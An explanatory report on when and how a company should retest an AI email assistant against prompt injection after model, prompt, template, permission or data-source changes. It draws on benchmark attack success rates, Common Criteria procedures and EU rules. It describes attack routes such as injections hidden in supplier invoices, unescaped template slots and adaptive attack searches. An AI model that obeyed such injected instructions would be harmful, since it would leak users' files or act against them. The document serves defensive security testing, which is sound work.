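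Most of the increase in successful attacks from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from one-shot persuasion, in which the attacker rewords the request once and gets no feedback. Its successes rose from 33 to 597. But the other attack, an adaptive search, became less effective on requests that endangered children, where its success rate fell from about 10% to 5.5%. A retest limited to those requests would have made the update look like an improvement.

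Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may be due to a better attacker. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its exact size, arguing that a better attacker should have raised the success of both kinds of attack by similar amounts. This argument isn't conclusive, because skill at rewording may matter more when the attacker gets only one try.

Fable 5 also looked better partly because it answered 56% of the attack prompts, while Fable 5.1 answered 76%. Among the prompts that each model answered, the adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1, so refusals don't explain the difference for persuasion.

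Franco could have removed the doubt about the attacker by also running the new attacker against the old model. A company should run this comparison before the provider withdraws the old model.

The company also has to decide how large a change it needs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent attacks on each version is roughly

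n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 5% takes about 280 attacks on each version, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. A small retest can therefore rule out a large increase but could easily miss a doubling.

### When the company changes its own system

An edit to a prompt can affect security even if the instructions stay the same. Many developers build prompts from templates with slots for outside text. In Handlebars, a common template tool, putting two curly brackets on each side of a slot's name converts characters such as "<" into codes, while putting three inserts the text unchanged. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) measured how often injected text made a model abandon its task and print a marker word. For GPT-4o mini, the rate was 54% with converted text and 68%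 with unchanged text. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 0% with both. A company would have to test its own model to find out whether the extra pair of brackets matters.

Changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation) can matter too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests on claude.ai. An administrator who shortens a prompt to save money might delete instructions like these.

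Some settings affect security by accident. In *INFUSE*, an AI judge rated 19.6% of attacks successful on average, but only 3.2% of those against Claude Sonnet 4.6. *INFUSE* warns against reading the low figure as robustness, because a cost limit had cut that model's runs short. If the email assistant has a similar limit, raising it could let attacks finish that it previously cut short.

New permissions can increase the harm from an attack without changing how often the model obeys injections. An assistant that can only draft replies can't leak a file unless a person sends the draft, while one with permission to send can leak it alone. The old success rate also may not apply to the new actions. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web content, separates attacks that only need the agent to give a certain answer from attacks that need it to change something in an application.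 Against Claude Sonnet 5, adaptive attacks of the first kind succeeded on 40.57% of tasks and those of the second kind on 7.90%. Against Kimi K2, the rates were 97.00% and 91.41%. The gap differs between models, so a company that had tested only a read-only assistant couldn't work out the second rate from the first.

The suppliers' folder gives outsiders a new way to reach the assistant. In March, an outsider could reach it only by email, which the spam filter might block. Now she can put an injection in an invoice, and the assistant may read it whenever someone asks about that supplier. The company needs to test this route even though the model, the prompt and the permissions to act have not changed.

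### When only the attackers change

A system can become less secure even if nobody changes it. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against several models rose more steeply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, so a test that ended after 4,000 would have missed the steeper rise. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have found effective strategies at that stage and reused them.

Replaying old attacks is a poor way to check for this kind of change, and it can rank models in the wrong order. BrowseSafe++ started with fixed injections and then revised them, allowing up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The fixed injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 0.59% against Kimi K2, so a company that replaced Sonnet 5 with Kimi K2 would think it had improved its security. After revision, the rates were 30.66% against Sonnet 5 and 95.41% against Kimi K2.

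Nobody knows how long a typical result stays valid. Talluri (2026) writes in *AUTO-ART* that no academic laboratory runs large, long-term studies of how attacks change in the field. A company that tests at fixed intervals must therefore use its judgment to choose the interval, and it should also retest when it learns of a relevant new attack technique.

### How Common Criteria handles change

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Each certificate applies to an evaluated configuration, meaning a specific version of the product with specific settings, in an environment that the developer describes. For example, the developer might assume that administrators are trustworthy and that the device is in a locked room. If a buyer turns on an untested feature or leaves the device in an open office, the certificate doesn't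 cover that use.

CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the standard, sets out a procedure for changes:

1. The developer lists the differences from the certified version.
2. The developer works out which evidence they affect, such as the design documents, the tests or the analysis of vulnerabilities, and writes an impact analysis report.
3. The certification body decides whether the effect on assurance is minor or major.
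4. After a minor change, the body adds the new version to the existing certificate. After a major change, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply.

A small change to a product can have a large effect on its security, so a bug fix may count as a minor or a major change. Because several minor changes can add up to a major one, IPA, which runs Japan's certification scheme, tells developers to compare each new version with both the originally certified version and the previous one. Under IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*, approval of a minor change doesn't extend the certificate's validity.

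The minor-change procedure gives no assurance against new attacks. For that, the product needs a re-assessment, in which a laboratory updates its analysis of vulnerabilities and repeats attacks where necessary, even if the product is the same. If the product fails and the certificate holder doesn't publish the report, the certificate moves to an archive. (These details come from the 2021 edition. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), the Swedish certification body's rules, follows version 3.1, from February 2024.)

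The company could adopt much of this. It can use its record of the configuration and assumptions as the evaluated configuration, compare each change with the March version, and keep a separate schedule for retesting against new attacks.

Other parts of the procedure don't suit a hosted AI model. Common Criteria relies on a developer who knows what changed, but the provider of a hosted model can change it even if the company does nothing. A fixed version helps if the provider offers one, but the provider may still change the filters around it or eventually withdraw it.

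The company can watch for unannounced changes by regularly running a fixed set of injections on its staging copy with the filters off. Injections that work about half the time are best for this, because their success rate can noticeably rise or fall. If 40 of them usually produce about 20 successes, a week with 32 would be worth investigating. These runs can help detect a change, but for the reasons already given, they can't measure the new risk.

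Impact analysis is also much harder for a model. An engineer can often trace a change in ordinary software to the functions it affects, but nobody can read a new set of weights and work out which injections will now succeed. Under the 2021 procedure, a change to software outside the certified product is probably minor if the interface stays the same. A provider can replace a hosted model behind the same interface, so a company that applied this rule to its assistant could classify the most important change as minor. The company should treat every new model version as a major change until tests show otherwise.

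### What the rules require

The EU AI Act sets binding rules, but its strictest security duties apply only to high-risk systems. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't high-risk, but one that also ranks job applicants probably is. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, but it doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a retesting interval. Article 9 requires testing before a system goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. It allows tests in real-world conditions but doesn't require them.

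Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules) and that affects compliance. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, and if another company makes the modification, that company takes on the provider's duties. A provider that planned for model updates in its first assessment may not need a new assessment after each update, although Article 15 still applies.

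The EU has postponed these high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties, including adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to testing models with tools and surrounding software that match the expected use. They must also update their report on a model when a material change, such as access to new tools, undermines their reasons for accepting its risks. The chapter covers large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, so a provider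 could follow it fully without testing whether an email assistant leaks price lists.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends measuring performance in conditions similar to deployment, documenting how far the results generalise, and monitoring the system in use. So for most companies with an email assistant, no rule specifically requires a retest after they edit a prompt or add a data source, though contracts and data protection law may still require suitable security.

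### Dividing the work

The provider can inspect the model, knows how it was trained and can run hundreds of thousands of attacks. The company knows what its mailboxes contain, what the assistant may do and how its staff behave. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the system being evaluated as a combination of the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates authority. By that description, neither the provider nor the company can test the whole system alone.

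What developers disclose varies widely. In VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic gave attack success rates for four settings, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google claimed greater resistance without giving numbers. Meta reported that its guardrails cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, but that reduction doesn't measure how well its model resists attacks on its own. Zhu and Cai warn that developers' own reports often don't give the complete totals behind their percentages.

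For the company to use the provider's tests, the provider should disclose:

- the exact model version and safeguards in each test, and whether customers get the same safeguards by default
- the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts, with results for each goal and channel
- the number of tests, and the rates with and without safeguards
- planned changes, early enough for customers to compare the old and new versions.

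For the provider to run relevant tests, the company should disclose:

- the assistant's prompt, tools, permissions and memory
- the data sources it reads, and who can write to them
- what staff must approve, and how often they approve without reading
- any successful attack, with the configuration in which it worked.

Some of this would help attackers, so the two sides may need to share it under a confidentiality agreement. The company can still make a useful claim to its managers or customers without revealing the details of an attack. The claim should state the configuration, the attacker, the result and the expiry date. With illustrative figures, it might read:

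> From 7 to 18 September 2026, two testers and an automated search program attacked a staging copy of our email assistant. The copy used the model, prompt, tools, permissions and filter settings in configuration record 14. The testers knew our filter rules and saw the result of every attempt, and the program made 2,000 attempts. They pursued five goals by email and through the suppliers' folder, and achieved two, each after more than 500 attempts. We also planted 60 harmless injections in live mailboxes, and none succeeded. If those injections were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar ones is about 5%. We did not test stolen staff accounts, malicious add-ons or messages in languages other than English. These results apply only to configuration 14 and do not show that the assistant is secure against other attacks. If the configuration changes or we learn of a relevant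 attack technique, we will not rely on the affected results until we have retested. All the results expire on 18 March 2027.
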